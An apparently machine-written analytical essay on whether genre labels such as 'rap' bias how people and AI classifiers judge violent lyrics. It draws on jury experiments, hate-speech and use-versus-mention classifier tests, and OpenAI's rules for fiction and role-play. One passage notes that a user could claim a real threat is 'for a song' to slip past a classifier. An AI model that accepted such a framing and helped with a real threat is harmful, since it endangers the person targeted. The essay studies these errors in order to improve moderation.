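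In the third study, the average overall reaction was 4.06 among readers given no genre label, 4.10 among those given the country label, and 4.72 among those given the rap label. So the rap label made readers harsher than they were with no label, and the country label didn't make them more forgiving.

### From the song to its writer

A moderator deciding whether to report a user judges the person as well as the text. In *Imagining Violent Criminals*, Dunbar and Kubrin (2018) gave 548 people the Kingston Trio lines and told them that the man who wrote them was an aspiring songwriter and that the song was rap, country or heavy metal. Participants then rated 12 statements about him on a seven-point scale, including whether he was honest, whether he was threatening and whether he had a criminal record.

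Readers rated the supposed rapper's character worst, at 4.79, compared with 4.49 for the metal writer and 4.34 for the country writer. They also thought he was more likely to be involved in crime (*d* = 0.29), have a criminal record (0.27) and belong to a gang (0.55). The gang result is the largest label effect in any of these experiments, even though the eight lines don't mention a gang. Metal also has a violent reputation, but readers didn't judge the metal writer significantly more harshly than the country writer.

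The evidence is mixed on whether the label "rap" affects readers because they associate it with Black artists. New Jersey State Bar Foundation (2023) quotes Fried telling NPR that her subjects also saw more danger in a song they associated with a Black artist. Later experiments mostly did not find this effect. Stating the songwriter's race made no difference in the third study of 2016. In 2018, readers who saw a photo of a young white man rated him slightly worse (4.79) than other readers rated a young Black man whose photo they saw (4.63), but the gap could be due to chance.

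The 2018 result is weaker than it looks because of how Dunbar and Kubrin chose the two photos. They picked them from 38 faces because other people had rated the pair equally on traits such as "criminal" and "dangerous". This matching was a sensible way to keep one odd face from skewing the experiment, but it could also have removed some of the bias the researchers were looking for. If people tend to see Black faces as more dangerous, an equally rated pair must include an unusually menacing white man or an unusually harmless-looking Black man.

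Among readers who saw no photo, 81% of those given the rap label imagined the writer as a Black man, while 98% of the country group and 92% of the metal group imagined a white man. Readers who pictured a Black songwriter rated his character worse (4.63) than readers who pictured a white one (4.04), a *d* of 0.51. This difference could come from the rap label rather than racial bias, because nearly everyone who pictured a Black writer had also been told the lyrics were rap. As Dunbar and Kubrin acknowledge in a footnote, too few people pictured a white rapper or a Black country singer to separate the effect of race from that of genre.

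Akinseye, Alceste and Peters (2026), in *Art Battle*, compared rap with stand-up comedy, in which performers also say outrageous things in the first person. In two experiments, with 465 and 349 members of the public, participants saw rap as more criminal and more harmful than comedy, and the performer's race again had little effect. Overall, studies have repeatedly found an effect of genre but not a separate effect of stated race. People may hide racial bias when a researcher shows them a Black face and show it more freely when they can blame the music, but none of these studies can confirm that.

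### Words that already sound like rap

In 1999, Fischoff gave readers a description of a real defendant, an 18-year-old Black student in California who was a state champion in track and planned to go to college on an athletic scholarship. One group read only this description. A second group also learned that he was on trial for murdering a former girlfriend, a third also saw violent, sexually explicit rap lyrics he had written, and a fourth received both pieces of information. Prosecutors had used the lyrics in the actual case.

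Readers who saw the lyrics were more likely to think the student capable of murder, and they also thought worse of him in other ways. In Fischoff's most quoted result, readers who saw only the lyrics judged the student's character more harshly than those who saw only the accusation.

This can't be an effect of the genre label, because the comparison group read no song. The lyrics include a line about slapping a woman who won't let the speaker go. A reader who thinks less of a teenager for writing the lyrics may be reacting to that line, and might react the same way if it were in a country song.

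Putter, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Character judgements of rap music fans*, reused Fischoff's student and his lyrics. The important change was that the lyrics came from the student's favourite song and weren't the student's own. Half the versions made the student a woman. The sample was 300 people in Australia and the United States, with an average age of 22.

Readers rated the student from 1 to 6. These are the averages with the male and female versions combined:

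| What readers saw | Capable of murder | Sexually aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Biography only | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Accusation of murder | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Lyrics | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Both | 3.8 | 5.0 |

People judged a promising student who merely liked a song to be nearly as capable of murder as one who was on trial for murder. This is odd in Goffman's terms, because a fan is not even the author of the words.

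In the murder ratings, the accusation alone had a slightly more negative effect than the lyrics alone. The lyrics had a much stronger effect only on ratings of sexual aggression, which is their main subject. Press coverage gave a somewhat different result. Dolan (2026), in *People judge rap music fans as more capable of murder*, quotes Putter as saying that the lyrics appear to carry more weight than an accusation of murder. She based this on an open question about what readers had mainly considered. Among those who saw both, 45 answers mentioned the lyrics and 12 mentioned the accusation. But people are often poor at explaining their own judgements, so these counts may not reflect what influenced their ratings.

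The effect of the lyrics also depended on readers' attitudes to rap. When the student was accused of murder, the lyrics affected only readers with a low opinion of the genre. Without the accusation, they also affected readers with middling opinions.

The team's second experiment is the main null result in this literature. All 504 participants read Fischoff's lyrics, which were labeled as rap, metal, pop or electronic dance music, or given no genre. The genre label had no significant effect on either rating, although the sample was large enough to detect fairly small effects. The ratings also did not differ significantly by whether the description mentioned a murder charge, a domestic violence charge or no charge.

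This probably doesn't refute the earlier work, because most readers ignored the label. When asked what genre they would call the song, 81% said rap or one of its subgenres (the paper's abstract has 86%). Even among those who had just read that it was metal, 64% called it rap. Fried and Dunbar had deliberately used lyrics that could pass for several genres, whereas the lyrics Putter's team used could hardly be anything but rap. As a result, most readers in the pop and metal groups took them for rap too.

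The null result may also have occurred because the lyrics are so unpleasant that readers would have disliked a fan of them however they were labeled. Everyone in the second experiment saw the lyrics, so this explanation can't be checked. However, readers with better opinions of rap thought the student was less capable of murder, which is some evidence that views about the genre influenced their judgments.

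The label experiments apply most clearly to text whose genre is uncertain. Most people would recognise the example verse as rap within two lines, so hiding the word "rap" from a company's reviewers would change their judgments very little.

### Deciding first and reading second

Readers' views of a person can also shape how they read the lyrics. In Dunbar (2020), *Art or Confession?*, participants judged several pieces of evidence, including rap lyrics, first on their own and then as part of a trial, and gave a verdict. How they rated the lyrics didn't predict their verdict, but their verdict did affect whether they treated the lyrics as a confession, and the shift was stronger among those who thought the defendant guilty. UC Irvine quotes Dunbar's explanation that people with a "notion that the defendant is guilty" are more likely to view the lyrics as a confession.

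This matters because a likelihood ratio should measure only what a piece of evidence adds to the rest. Suppose the other evidence makes guilt three times as likely as innocence, a probability of 75%. The lyrics are stock material with a ratio of 1, so the probability should stay at 75%. If a juror who already leans towards guilt decides that the verse sounds like a confession and gives it a ratio of 6, the odds rise to 18 to 1, or about 95%. The juror has then counted the other evidence twice, once directly and once through its effect on how the verse sounded.

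It is reasonable to reinterpret a verse in light of context, as a reviewer does after learning that "bun" means "shot". If a man did shoot somebody on a corner, his song about a shooting like that is more likely to be about the real one. But if a reader takes the song literally because they already believe he shot somebody, it is a mistake to count that interpretation as further evidence that he did.

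Dunbar's results support only the first half of that account. Readers who believed the defendant was guilty did read the lyrics as more of a confession, but their ratings of the lyrics did not predict their verdicts, so there is no evidence that this reading made them surer of his guilt. Participants also chose their own verdicts, so a better test would assign the belief at random, for instance by telling half the readers that DNA had cleared the defendant. It would also give the lyrics to some juries and not others, and compare how often they convicted.

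Dunbar and Kubrin describe a 1995 experiment by Greene and Dodge in which people who read a trial summary were more likely to convict when the defendant had a criminal record, a different kind of bad character evidence. Violent lyrics could plausibly have a similar effect if they make a man look like someone with a record, but this inference combines results from two different experiments.

A review queue has the same problem of order, because the reviewer knows before reading a conversation that software has flagged it. Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich mention studies in which people rated a song as more graphic when they believed it was banned, and as more encouraging of suicide when they believed it might harm listeners. A "flagged" banner could plausibly bias a reviewer's reading of the example verse in the same way. A reviewer who leans towards the software's judgement adds much less as a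 second filter.

A simple precaution would be to have reviewers record a first impression of the verse before they see the score or the reason for the flag, and then read the whole conversation. This might slow them down, and none of these experimenters tested it.

### Whether the harsher readers were wrong

A song's genre can carry real information, so the label effect isn't quite proof of error, though critics of rap evidence tend to treat it that way. If rappers wrote about their own crimes more often than country singers do, readers would be right to take a rap verse slightly more literally.

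Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich say their results can't establish whether stereotypes about rappers are accurate, and that they know of no study on whether rappers commit more violence than other musicians. How often singers mention violence is a poor guide to how often they commit it, and the research they cite on content is mixed. One group found more violence in rap videos than in metal, country or rock videos, while another researcher found violence to be a regular theme in both rap and country lyrics.

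The lyrics in the experiments did not describe real events. The Kingston Trio had not shot a deputy, so a reader who rated their song 3 out of 9 for real experience and one who rated it 2 were both judging an invented story. The researchers showed that the label changes people's ratings, but they could not show how much it should change them.

Real jurors also get much more information. They hear the lyrics read aloud or watch a video, and they know the charge, listen to witnesses and argue with eleven other people. Most participants in these studies read a few lines on a screen, alone, about a person they would never see. The experiments could therefore exaggerate the effect, because people rely on stereotypes most when they know little else. They could also understate it, because a folk song from 1960 is much milder than the thirteen pages of lyrics that Skinner's jury heard, and a detective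 reading aloud is more persuasive than a survey form.

Dunbar, Kubrin and Scurich propose testing whether expert testimony or an instruction from the judge would correct the bias. Several courts already rely on these remedies.

A company moderator's situation is closer to the experiments than a juror's is. A moderator who has three minutes, a short piece of text, no expert and no one to argue with is in nearly the same position as a Mechanical Turk worker.

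### When readers write the training labels

People like these readers also help to build classifiers. A developer collects thousands of texts, pays people to label each one as a threat or not, and trains a program to reproduce the labels. If the labelers judge rap more harshly, the program can learn to treat slang, guns and rhyme as signs of a threat. This is an inference from the experiments above, whose participants were not labeling training data. The next section covers tests of the software itself.

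A small average bias could still have a large effect on such labels. Suppose markers call a text a threat only when they find it extreme, and 10% of them would call a particular lyric a threat when it is labelled country. If ratings follow a bell curve and the rap label shifts the curve up by a *d* of 0.35, about 18% would call the same lyric a threat. For a milder lyric, the share would rise from 1% to 2.4%. The relative increase in false alarms grows as the cut-off gets further above the lyric's average rating.

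Taking a majority vote of three markers doesn't fix this, because voting cancels out the markers' individual quirks but not the bias they share. It lowers both rates, from 10% to about 3% and from 18% to about 8%, but the rap version is then marked a "threat" nearly three times as often as the other version, instead of less than twice as often.

Choosing different markers might help. Dunbar and Kubrin found the label effect only in readers over 33, and it was stronger in people who never listened to rap. Age also mattered in Fried's research and in the first 2016 study, though not clearly in the second. Putter's readers were more lenient if they thought well of the genre. But researchers can't randomly assign people to like rap, and rap listeners may differ from other people in many ways.

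Lenient raters could also make the opposite mistake and miss a real threat. None of these experiments included a threat that its author meant, so the researchers could measure how harshly people read the texts but not how often they would make this mistake. To measure both, a developer would have to give the same raters a mix of harmless verses and real threats, with the genre labels shuffled.

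## Tests of classifiers on quoted, fictional and lyrical text

A chatbot company's reviewers mostly see conversations that software has flagged. If the software can't distinguish songwriters from people planning shootings, the review queue fills with songwriters' conversations, and reviewers never see the plans the software missed. Researchers have measured such errors mainly in hate speech detection, where the closest equivalent to persona speech is a post that repeats hateful words to object to them.

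### How software turns a verse into a flag

A developer starts with a written definition of what the software should find. People or a language model use the definition to label example texts. The developer can then train a program to reproduce the labels or, instead of training one, put the definition into a prompt for a general-purpose language model. Either way, the software usually gives each new text a score and flags the text if the score passes a *threshold* the developer chose.

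A label's definition can leave out the difference between speaker and author. Blandfort, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Multimodal Social Media Analysis for Gang Violence Prevention*, built software to help outreach workers in Chicago find tweets that might lead to violence. They counted a tweet as "aggression" if it included an insult, a threat, a plan for retaliation or a mention of physical violence. The example verse mentions a shooting, so it qualifies no matter who wrote it or why. This definition suits an outreach worker, who may want to calm a quarrel whether or not the insults are sincere, much better than it suits a company looking for users who plan to shoot someone.

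Definitions of hate speech have a similar gap. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (Melis, Lapesa and Assenmacher, 2025) breaks 20 of them into 14 elements, such as the target of the abuse and its possible consequences. None of the 14 is about whether the author means what the text expresses. The paper's basic definition covers content that "conveys malevolent intentions" towards people because of their group's characteristics, which includes a bigoted villain's speech in a novel.

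The labels are also a problem, because people apply the same label differently. In *Annotating Twitter Data from Vulnerable Populations*, Patton, Blandfort and colleagues (2019) had two Black Chicagoans with local knowledge and two trained social work students label 1,851 tweets that contained images and came from young people connected to gangs. The students called 2.9% and 4.8% of the tweets aggressive, while the local experts called 13.4% and 20.3% aggressive. In about 95% of the disagreements between the two groups, it was the local experts who saw aggression.

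In some of the label experiments, by contrast, the insiders, who were rap listeners, were more lenient. Patton and colleagues suggest that a missed threat could get someone the experts knew killed, and that the students may have been wary of stereotyping Black teenagers. There is no answer key, so we can't tell from these numbers which group was right, only how much they disagreed. The developer still has to turn the votes into one label for each tweet. At least one annotator saw aggression in 457 of the tweets, and a majority saw it in 185, so accepting a single vote instead of requiring a majority more than doubles the number of "aggressive" examples.

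A classifier learns whatever separates the labelled groups in its training data, which may have nothing to do with the definition of the category. In *Used, Mentioned, or Condemned?*, Yadav and Bhardwaj (2026) examined 500 comments in Hinglish, a mix of Hindi and English, with placeholders in place of the offensive words. A rule that called a comment misogynistic whenever it contained a placeholder classified all 500 correctly. Something similar could easily happen with violence if a developer took the real threats from police files and the harmless examples from office chat. The classifier could then score very well by detecting slang and mentions of guns.

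With a prompted model, information about the author can be lost even earlier, because the prompt can omit it. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four recent models on hate speech, giving each the name of the category, the two permitted labels and the text. The test sentences were artificial, so there was no author information to include. But a company that sends a classifier one message from a real chat this way discards the title, the earlier messages and any other context that could frame it.

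*A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on open AI systems, recommends adjusting the classifier's threshold to balance false alarms against misses. This works only if real threats tend to score higher than songs. If the example verse and a genuine plan both score 0.9, no threshold can separate them. Sending only the doubtful cases to a human may not help much either. MiniMax M3.1 Flash, one of the models Wang and Song tested, reported a confidence of at least 0.9 in 84% of its wrong answers.

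### Quoting hateful words to object to them

Philosophers distinguish *using* a word from *mentioning* it. "Bananas have a peel" uses the word "bananas", while "'Bananas' has seven letters" mentions it. Someone who writes "stop calling her that" and repeats the insult so that readers know what "that" was has mentioned the insult without insulting anybody. Posts that object to harmful speech, known as *counterspeech*, often mention harmful words.

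Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*, tested whether software can distinguish using words from mentioning them. They used pairs of texts in which one was hateful or spread misinformation and the other was a reply objecting to it. Human experts wrote the replies to hate speech, while social media users and recruited writers wrote the replies to misinformation. Across 1,826 pairs, the longest run of words shared by a reply and the text it answered averaged 3.4 words.

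Three OpenAI models, including GPT-4, had to decide whether a text used harmful language or mentioned it. GPT-4 mistook 20.0% of the counterspeech about hate for use, but only 4.4% of the real hate speech for mention. For misinformation, the figures were 23.4% and 3.9%.

The other question was the one a moderator cares about, which is whether the text is hate speech (or misinformation). Several older programs took this part of the test as well. The last column below divides the share of hate speech each program flagged by the share of counterspeech it flagged, which gives the likelihood ratio of a flag:

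| Program | Counterspeech wrongly flagged | Hate speech missed | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen HateBERT | 24.4% | 77.8% | 0.9 |
| Perspective, toxicity score | 20.0% | 36.7% | 3.2 |
| RoBERTa hate speech | 17.8% | 26.7% | 4.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11.1% | 22.2% | 7.0 |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 20.0% | 9.0 |

ToxiGen HateBERT flagged counterspeech slightly more often than hate speech, so its flags did not help tell the two apart. GPT-4 did best, but the sample was small and its 8.9% figure has a margin of error of about 5 points either way. On misinformation, GPT-4 wrongly flagged 10.2% of the replies and missed 8.0% of the false claims.

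Gligorić and colleagues argue that confusing use with mention causes the wrongful flags. GPT-4 flagged 15.8% of the counterspeech on which it had answered the use-or-mention question wrongly, compared with 4.5% where it had answered correctly. This gives their argument some support, but a confusingly written reply could cause both mistakes without one causing the other.

They also found more false alarms in texts with quotation marks, the most obvious sign of a mention. GPT-4 flagged 25.0% of the misinformation replies that contained quotation marks and 9.8% of the others. This may be because people save exact quotation for the worst remarks. There appear to have been only about 20 texts with quotation marks, so this finding could easily be unreliable.

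Changing the prompt gave better evidence on causes. The new version defined use and mention, stated that mentioning hateful language doesn't make a text hateful, gave worked examples, and had GPT-4 reason step by step. The share of anti-hate counterspeech it flagged fell from 8.9% to 1.6%, while the share of real hate speech it caught fell only from 80.0% to 77.6%. Hate speech had been 9 times as likely to be flagged as counterspeech, and was now about 50 times as likely. For misinformation, the same ratio rose from 9 to about 21. If the prompt had only made GPT-4 more lenient, GPT-4 would have caught far less hate speech. The worked examples alone, or the instruction alone, gave roughly half of the improvement on hate speech.

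Gligorić and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt could be abused. Someone could disguise harmful content as counterspeech, and a model that has learned to allow counterspeech might allow that content too. Their hateful examples were openly hateful, so the small rise in misses doesn't show how often the model would miss disguised ones.

This evidence also has limited bearing on fiction. Counterspeech normally contains a phrase that shows the author's view, such as "that's a lie". The example verse has no such phrase, and its author isn't quoting anybody. In Searle's terms, he is pretending to assert something, which is neither ordinary use nor mention. A model could learn to spot quotation and disapproval perfectly and still mistake the man in the car for the user.

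### What newer models score

In September 2026, Wang and Song tested four current models, all much newer than GPT-4, on HateCheck. This 2021 suite has 3,728 short English sentences covering 29 kinds of test, and some of the sentences quote hate speech to challenge it. The models were DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash, all suitable for labelling text in bulk. Their balanced accuracy, the average of their accuracy on hateful and on harmless sentences, ranged from 95.3% to 96.6%.

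MiniMax nonetheless flagged 27 of the 173 quoting sentences, or 15.6%. That rate is higher than GPT-4's in 2024, but the sentences were different, so it doesn't show that models have got worse. Wang and Song don't give this figure for the other three. They report that MiniMax's explanations often mentioned the quotation, and that in one case it penalised a phrase "even though it is presented as a quotation". If the explanations are accurate, MiniMax distinguished use from mention but classified both as hateful. A developer could try to fix that by stating in the prompt that quotation is allowed. But models' explanations don't always reflect how they reached an answer, so the new prompt would need its own test.

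Yadav and Bhardwaj built a stricter test out of pairs of Hinglish sentences. In 72 of the pairs, both sentences contain the same slur about a woman, but one applies it to her and the other condemns it. A program gets credit for a pair only if it labels both sentences correctly, so one that flags every slur scores zero, even though it would get half the sentences right under ordinary scoring.

The five programs trained for the study were simple and much weaker than a current language model. The best reached 93% accuracy on single sentences but only 82% on pairs. It mostly erred by missing slur use. In the pooled results, it missed 14 of the 72 sentences that used a slur and wrongly flagged none of the 72 that condemned one. A different program, tested on the full set of 416 sentences, made many errors in both directions, correctly classifying 68% of the condemning sentences and 75% of the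 slur-using ones.

A leading language model scored 100% on everything, but it had helped write the test, and Yadav and Bhardwaj sensibly call the result an optimistic ceiling. The best models of late 2026 would probably not find these short sentences difficult, but the test does not measure how they would handle a page of ambiguous fiction.

Some companies use small *guard models*, which check a user's request before the main model answers it. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) tested one on XSTest, a collection that includes harmless requests with alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program. The guard model wrongly flagged 4.0% of the harmless requests. The test's designers chose those requests to be tricky, so the rate on ordinary messages should be lower. If the 4.0% rate held for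 the 10 million hypothetical writers from earlier, there would be about 400,000 false alarms.

None of these tests contains rap lyrics or role-play written to be ambiguous. As of early December 2026, no well-known benchmark seems to present the same violent text once as fiction and once as a sincere statement, though an obscure one may exist. The accuracy of current models on persona speech is therefore mostly unknown, despite scores above 95% on hate speech.

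In *Uncovering Hidden Violent Tendencies in LLMs*, Myers and Gao (2025) described ten everyday conflicts to six models and tested how the models would respond in each. They advise community violence programmes not to use language models to detect violence yet. The advice may be right, but the experiment isn't strong evidence for it, because a model that picks "punch him" as its response might still be good at recognising a threat.

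### Where the errors come from

The most familiar cause of false alarms is that software relies on individual words. In the tests by Gligorić and colleagues, GPT-4 flagged 12.2% of the counterspeech defending Jewish people but 0.8% of the counterspeech defending migrants. It was also more likely to flag replies to vaccine misinformation if they contained terms such as "mRNA" and "gene therapy". *GLiGuard* (2026), a paper about a safety classifier, similarly reports that the classifier flagged harmless questions about family gatherings or romantic interest because the subject was sensitive. Some of the apparent false alarms in the paper's error analysis were labeling mistakes, since the text arguably deserved to be flagged.

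Relying on violent words also produces misses. In setting B, the most worrying part of the conversation is the information about the former partner, which contains no violent words. A program that searches for such words would flag the two shots from the window instead.

A more elaborate measure of wording can have the same weakness. *Violent music vs violence and music* (2020) scored the positive and negative emotion in 549 songs by 105 London drill artists with some gang affiliation. A preliminary comparison with three violent crime trends in the city found no relationship. City-wide trends can't show whether a particular song is a threat, but this result doesn't support treating grim lyrics as a measure of violence.

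Missing context causes another group of errors. Frey, Patton and colleagues (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inclusion*, hired two young men who had left gangs to explain tweets from Chicago neighbourhoods. The men could recognise song lyrics that outsiders might miss, and a reader who doesn't know that a tweet is a lyric can take it to mean something quite different. An earlier account of the project, *Using Natural Language Processing and Qualitative Analysis to Intervene in Gang Violence* (2016), describes a labelling step in which annotators looked for jokes, irony and rap lyrics, so the researchers had evidently noticed the danger early on. How often such misreadings happen is unknown, as Frey and colleagues give lyrics only as an example of local knowledge and don't count how often anybody took one for a threat.

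More context can fix some of these mistakes. *Detecting Gang-Involved Escalation on Social Media Using Context* (2018) compared several classifiers on tweets from the same community. The author of one tweet swore and used a devil emoji while mourning someone. A classifier without context labelled the tweet aggression, while one with context correctly labelled it loss. Both classifiers mislabelled other tweets, including one with a hashtag about a jailed acquaintance. The software could treat that hashtag only as a rare word.

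The order of messages can matter too. Patton, Rambow and colleagues (2018) found in *Expressions of loss predict aggressive comments on Twitter among gang-involved youth* that aggressive tweets increased in the two days after tweets about loss. A classifier that sees one tweet at a time can't use this pattern. A classifier that did use it would still only predict aggressive tweets, most of which presumably don't lead to a shooting.

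Software that looks for suicide risk has the same problem, because people post lines from sad songs without quotation marks. A false alarm there is usually less harmful, at least if it leads to an offer of help, but a police visit can be very harmful.

Biased labels are harder to correct because the software is doing what its developer trained it to do. Wang and Song cite two 2019 studies, by Sap and colleagues and by Davidson and colleagues, as finding that classifiers flag too much text in African American Vernacular English. *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025) warns that emotion-recognition software, trained mostly on General American English, may misinterpret the same dialect. Stanford HAI's *Covert Racism in AI* (2024) reports that general-purpose language models also remain biased against speakers of African American English, despite developers' efforts to remove stereotypes.

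Some errors arise before a classifier labels a text, when software misidentifies parts of speech. A standard program for this task was 81.5% accurate on the Chicago tweets that Frey and colleagues studied, and a version they built with local help reached 89.8%. Rap often uses the same dialect as these tweets, so a classifier could misjudge a verse because of its grammar as well as its references to guns.

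Gligorić and colleagues seem to generalize too broadly when they treat dialect bias as another sign that software can't distinguish use from mention. A teenager who greets a friend with a swear word is using the word, and a classifier that flags the greeting is wrong about what the word means between friends. Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use about themselves, are similar. GLM flagged 13 harmless sentences about Black people in HateCheck, and eight of them contained reclaimed slurs. Whether such a word is hateful depends heavily on who is speaking, which software can't determine from the sentence alone.

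A label can be correct under a definition of hate speech and still miss violence that a company wants to catch. HateCheck counts "She should be killed" as not hateful because the sentence doesn't attack anyone for belonging to a protected group. All four models tended to flag such personal abuse anyway, which the benchmark scored as an error, though a company worried about violence would want the flag. DeepSeek did the opposite with a test sentence in which the speaker announces a plan to murder a particular woman. It recognised the violent intent but labelled the sentence not hateful, on the grounds that it attacked one woman and not a group. That label arguably fits the definition, but a company that used the hate label as its only filter would have let the sentence through.

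A better definition doesn't reliably solve this. Wang and Song added HateCheck's own definition to the prompt, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, but Hy4 still missed hateful sentences about women more often than the same sentences about other groups. The gap fell from 8.3 to 6.7 percentage points, a change small enough to be chance. The definition didn't list immigration status, and Hy4 missed more hateful sentences about immigrants than it had without the definition. Adding "ignore fiction" to a definition could have similar side effects, but a definition that says nothing about authors leaves the model to guess.

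The last cause, excessive trust in a stated fictional frame, has the least evidence. A user who wants help with a real threat can type "this is for a song", and a classifier that treats the phrase as proof will miss the threat. None of the tests above measured how often that happens. The closest evidence is that GLM labelled the murder sentence a "hyperbolic expression of frustration". When only the target changed, to a trans person, GLM labelled the sentence an explicit threat of violence. Its reading of the author's intent therefore depended on who the target was.

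That is especially worrying in setting B, where the target is a woman the user knows. Three of the four models often classified hateful sentences about women as personal dislike or frustration with an individual rather than hate. Hy4 did so in 22 of the 30 sentence templates where it failed to flag the version about women but flagged the same words about another group. A threat against a former partner is also personal, but it isn't safe to ignore.

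### The same verse, changed one detail at a time

A test that isolated the problem would keep the verse the same and vary what surrounds it. The user could say nothing about the narrator, say he is made up, or say "I mean every word". The label could be "rap", "country" or nothing. The text could include a private person's name and routine, or name no one. The user could ask for better rhymes, or ask which nights her street is empty. Combining these options gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 36 versions of each verse.

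The verses should be new, so that no model has seen them in training. Their genre should also be uncertain, because readers in Putter's experiment mostly ignored labels that didn't fit the lyrics, and a model might do the same with a rap verse marked "country".

The model would then give two scores, one for whether the author approves of what the speaker did and one for whether the author plans to hurt somebody. A single score for "harmful" would mix them up. To check that a model can separate them, the researchers could also add the line about the victim's mother, who leaves the porch light on, to half the versions. A sensible model's scores would probably move like this:

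| Change | Endorsement | Real intent |
|---|---|---|
| The label changes from "country" to "rap" | Little or none | Little or none |
| The user says the narrator is made up | Somewhat lower | Somewhat lower |
| The user says he means every word | Higher | Higher |
| The user adds the line about the mother | Probably lower | Little or none |
| The user adds a real person's name and routine | Little or none | Higher |
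| The user asks when her street is empty | Little or none | Much higher |

Wang and Song's measure would suit the genre label. For each sentence template, they take a model's error on one group, subtract its average error on the other groups, and then average the results over the templates. Suppose a model wrongly flags 12 of 100 harmless verses when the label is "rap", 5 when it is "country" and 7 when there is no label. The excess for rap is 12 minus the average of 5 and 7, or 6 percentage points. The verses are identical in every version, so the label must have caused the difference.

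Pair scoring would catch a model that flags everything or nothing. A model would get credit for a verse only if it did not flag the verse with the request for rhymes but flagged the same verse with the woman's name and the question about her street.

The researchers would measure excessive trust by comparing how often a model flags the most worrying versions with and without the claim that the narrator is made up. If it flags 80% without the claim and 10% with it, a five-word claim from the user has outweighed almost all the other evidence. Some drop is reasonable, but the researchers can't tell from this test how large it should be, because nobody knows how often dangerous writers make such a claim.

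The test also can't fully measure how often a classifier misses real intent, because the researchers would have written or commissioned every verse and no writer would be planning violence. They would need a second set of texts from people who did plan violence, along with harmless texts from similar people. Texts by people who planned violence are rare, and police files would over-represent writers careless enough to get caught.

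Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model is accurate enough to justify the most serious actions a company can take. If a model raised no false alarms on 1,800 separate harmless texts, its actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 1 in 600. At that rate, it would wrongly flag more than 16,000 of 10 million harmless writers.

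## Developers' rules for fiction and role-play, and how models follow them

A chatbot has to reply to a violent verse as well as classify it. OpenAI publishes its rules for such replies in the Model Spec, which includes examples of good and bad answers. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes its rules in a document it calls a constitution.

OpenAI replaced its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. An earlier edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025), has many examples that bear on violent fiction. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) reviewed the changes and found the new Spec "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one. Most of the old rules therefore probably still apply, though OpenAI may have reworded or dropped individual examples.

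### What a model may write

Every rule in the Spec has a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a "root" rule, but users can override the weakest defaults without mentioning them. For example, a user who asks for a realistic pirate implicitly asks for swearing.

The rule against extreme gore has exceptions, including one for "artistic" contexts, but the rule against detailed, actionable steps for illegal or harmful activities applies "regardless of context". In OpenAI's example, a model may describe in general terms how methamphetamine is made, but may not give precise quantities, temperatures or durations. A novelist can therefore get a bloody murder scene or a chemist who talks about her work, but not a monologue detailed enough to follow in a lab.

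The example verse is nowhere near either limit. It has two shots and no blood, and nobody could learn to do anything from it.

OpenAI's rules are looser for text the user already has. A model may translate, summarise or correct material it wouldn't write from scratch, as long as it adds nothing dangerous, because the user gains little from a tidier copy. This reasoning suits setting A, where the user wants better rhymes for a verse he pasted in, but fits setting B badly. In one of OpenAI's examples, the model turns an alumni directory into a spreadsheet of names and phone numbers. By the same logic, it could polish a verse containing a former partner's routine. The exception doesn't override the ban on helping with illegal acts, but that ban protects the former partner only if the model realises that the user means to threaten her.

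For role-play and creative work, OpenAI wants the model to comply "without attempting to impose an objective point of view". The model can therefore let the gang boss in setting D boast without adding a paragraph on the social costs of gangs. A bigoted villain is harder to write under OpenAI's rules, which allow hateful content when a model presents it from an objective point of view for critical or educational purposes. That description fits a history lesson better than a racist character's speech, so a cautious model could easily describe a villain as bigoted without showing it in the villain's words.

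In December 2025, OpenAI added stricter principles for users aged 13 to 17, which it announced in *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025). The principles rule out first-person violent role-play, even when it isn't graphic or is presented as fiction. A sixteen-year-old who wants to talk to the gang boss should therefore get a different answer from an adult, if OpenAI has estimated his age correctly.

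The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy lists things that users may not do with Google's models, but lets the company make exceptions for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic purposes. A writer can't tell from the policy in advance whether a particular scene will count as art.

### Working out what the user wants

OpenAI tells its models to assume good intentions when a request is ambiguous and to refuse when the user reveals bad ones. For example, a model should calculate the volume of a spherical bomb with a radius of one metre if a user simply asks for it, but should refuse if the user asks for help building the bomb and wants the volume in order to buy enough explosives.

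The refusal can hardly prevent anything, since the formula is in school textbooks. OpenAI's stated reason is that helping would be "an implicit endorsement" of what the user plans to do. The rule therefore depends on the user's intent, and a model that confuses the author with a character will apply it wrongly. If a character in a thriller says he is buying explosives, the user has not told the model about a real plan.

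The Spec also has an example in which the user writes only "I want to shoot someone." OpenAI's preferred reply suggests talking to someone he trusts, and the Spec treats a bare refusal as a minor fault. The user hasn't asked for anything, so there is nothing to refuse. The user in setting A has written something just as violent, but he has also asked for better rhymes, and a model that suggested professional support would misread him.

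One of OpenAI's rules conflicts with asking the user who will read the verse, which looked sensible in setting B. When intent is unclear, the model should "never ask the user to clarify their intent" in order to decide whether to refuse, though it may ask questions that help it do the job better. "Is this for a track?" could serve either purpose, and the user can't tell which.

A good argument for the rule is that most people who get such a question are harmless and may find it insulting, while dangerous users can lie. But some do tell the truth. The earlier invented numbers for setting B had 20 dangerous writers and about 500 harmless ones. Suppose the model would otherwise help all of them, and 5 of the 20 admit when asked that they are sending the verse to her. Asking lets the model turn those 5 away, and the 15 who lie get only the help they would have got anyway.

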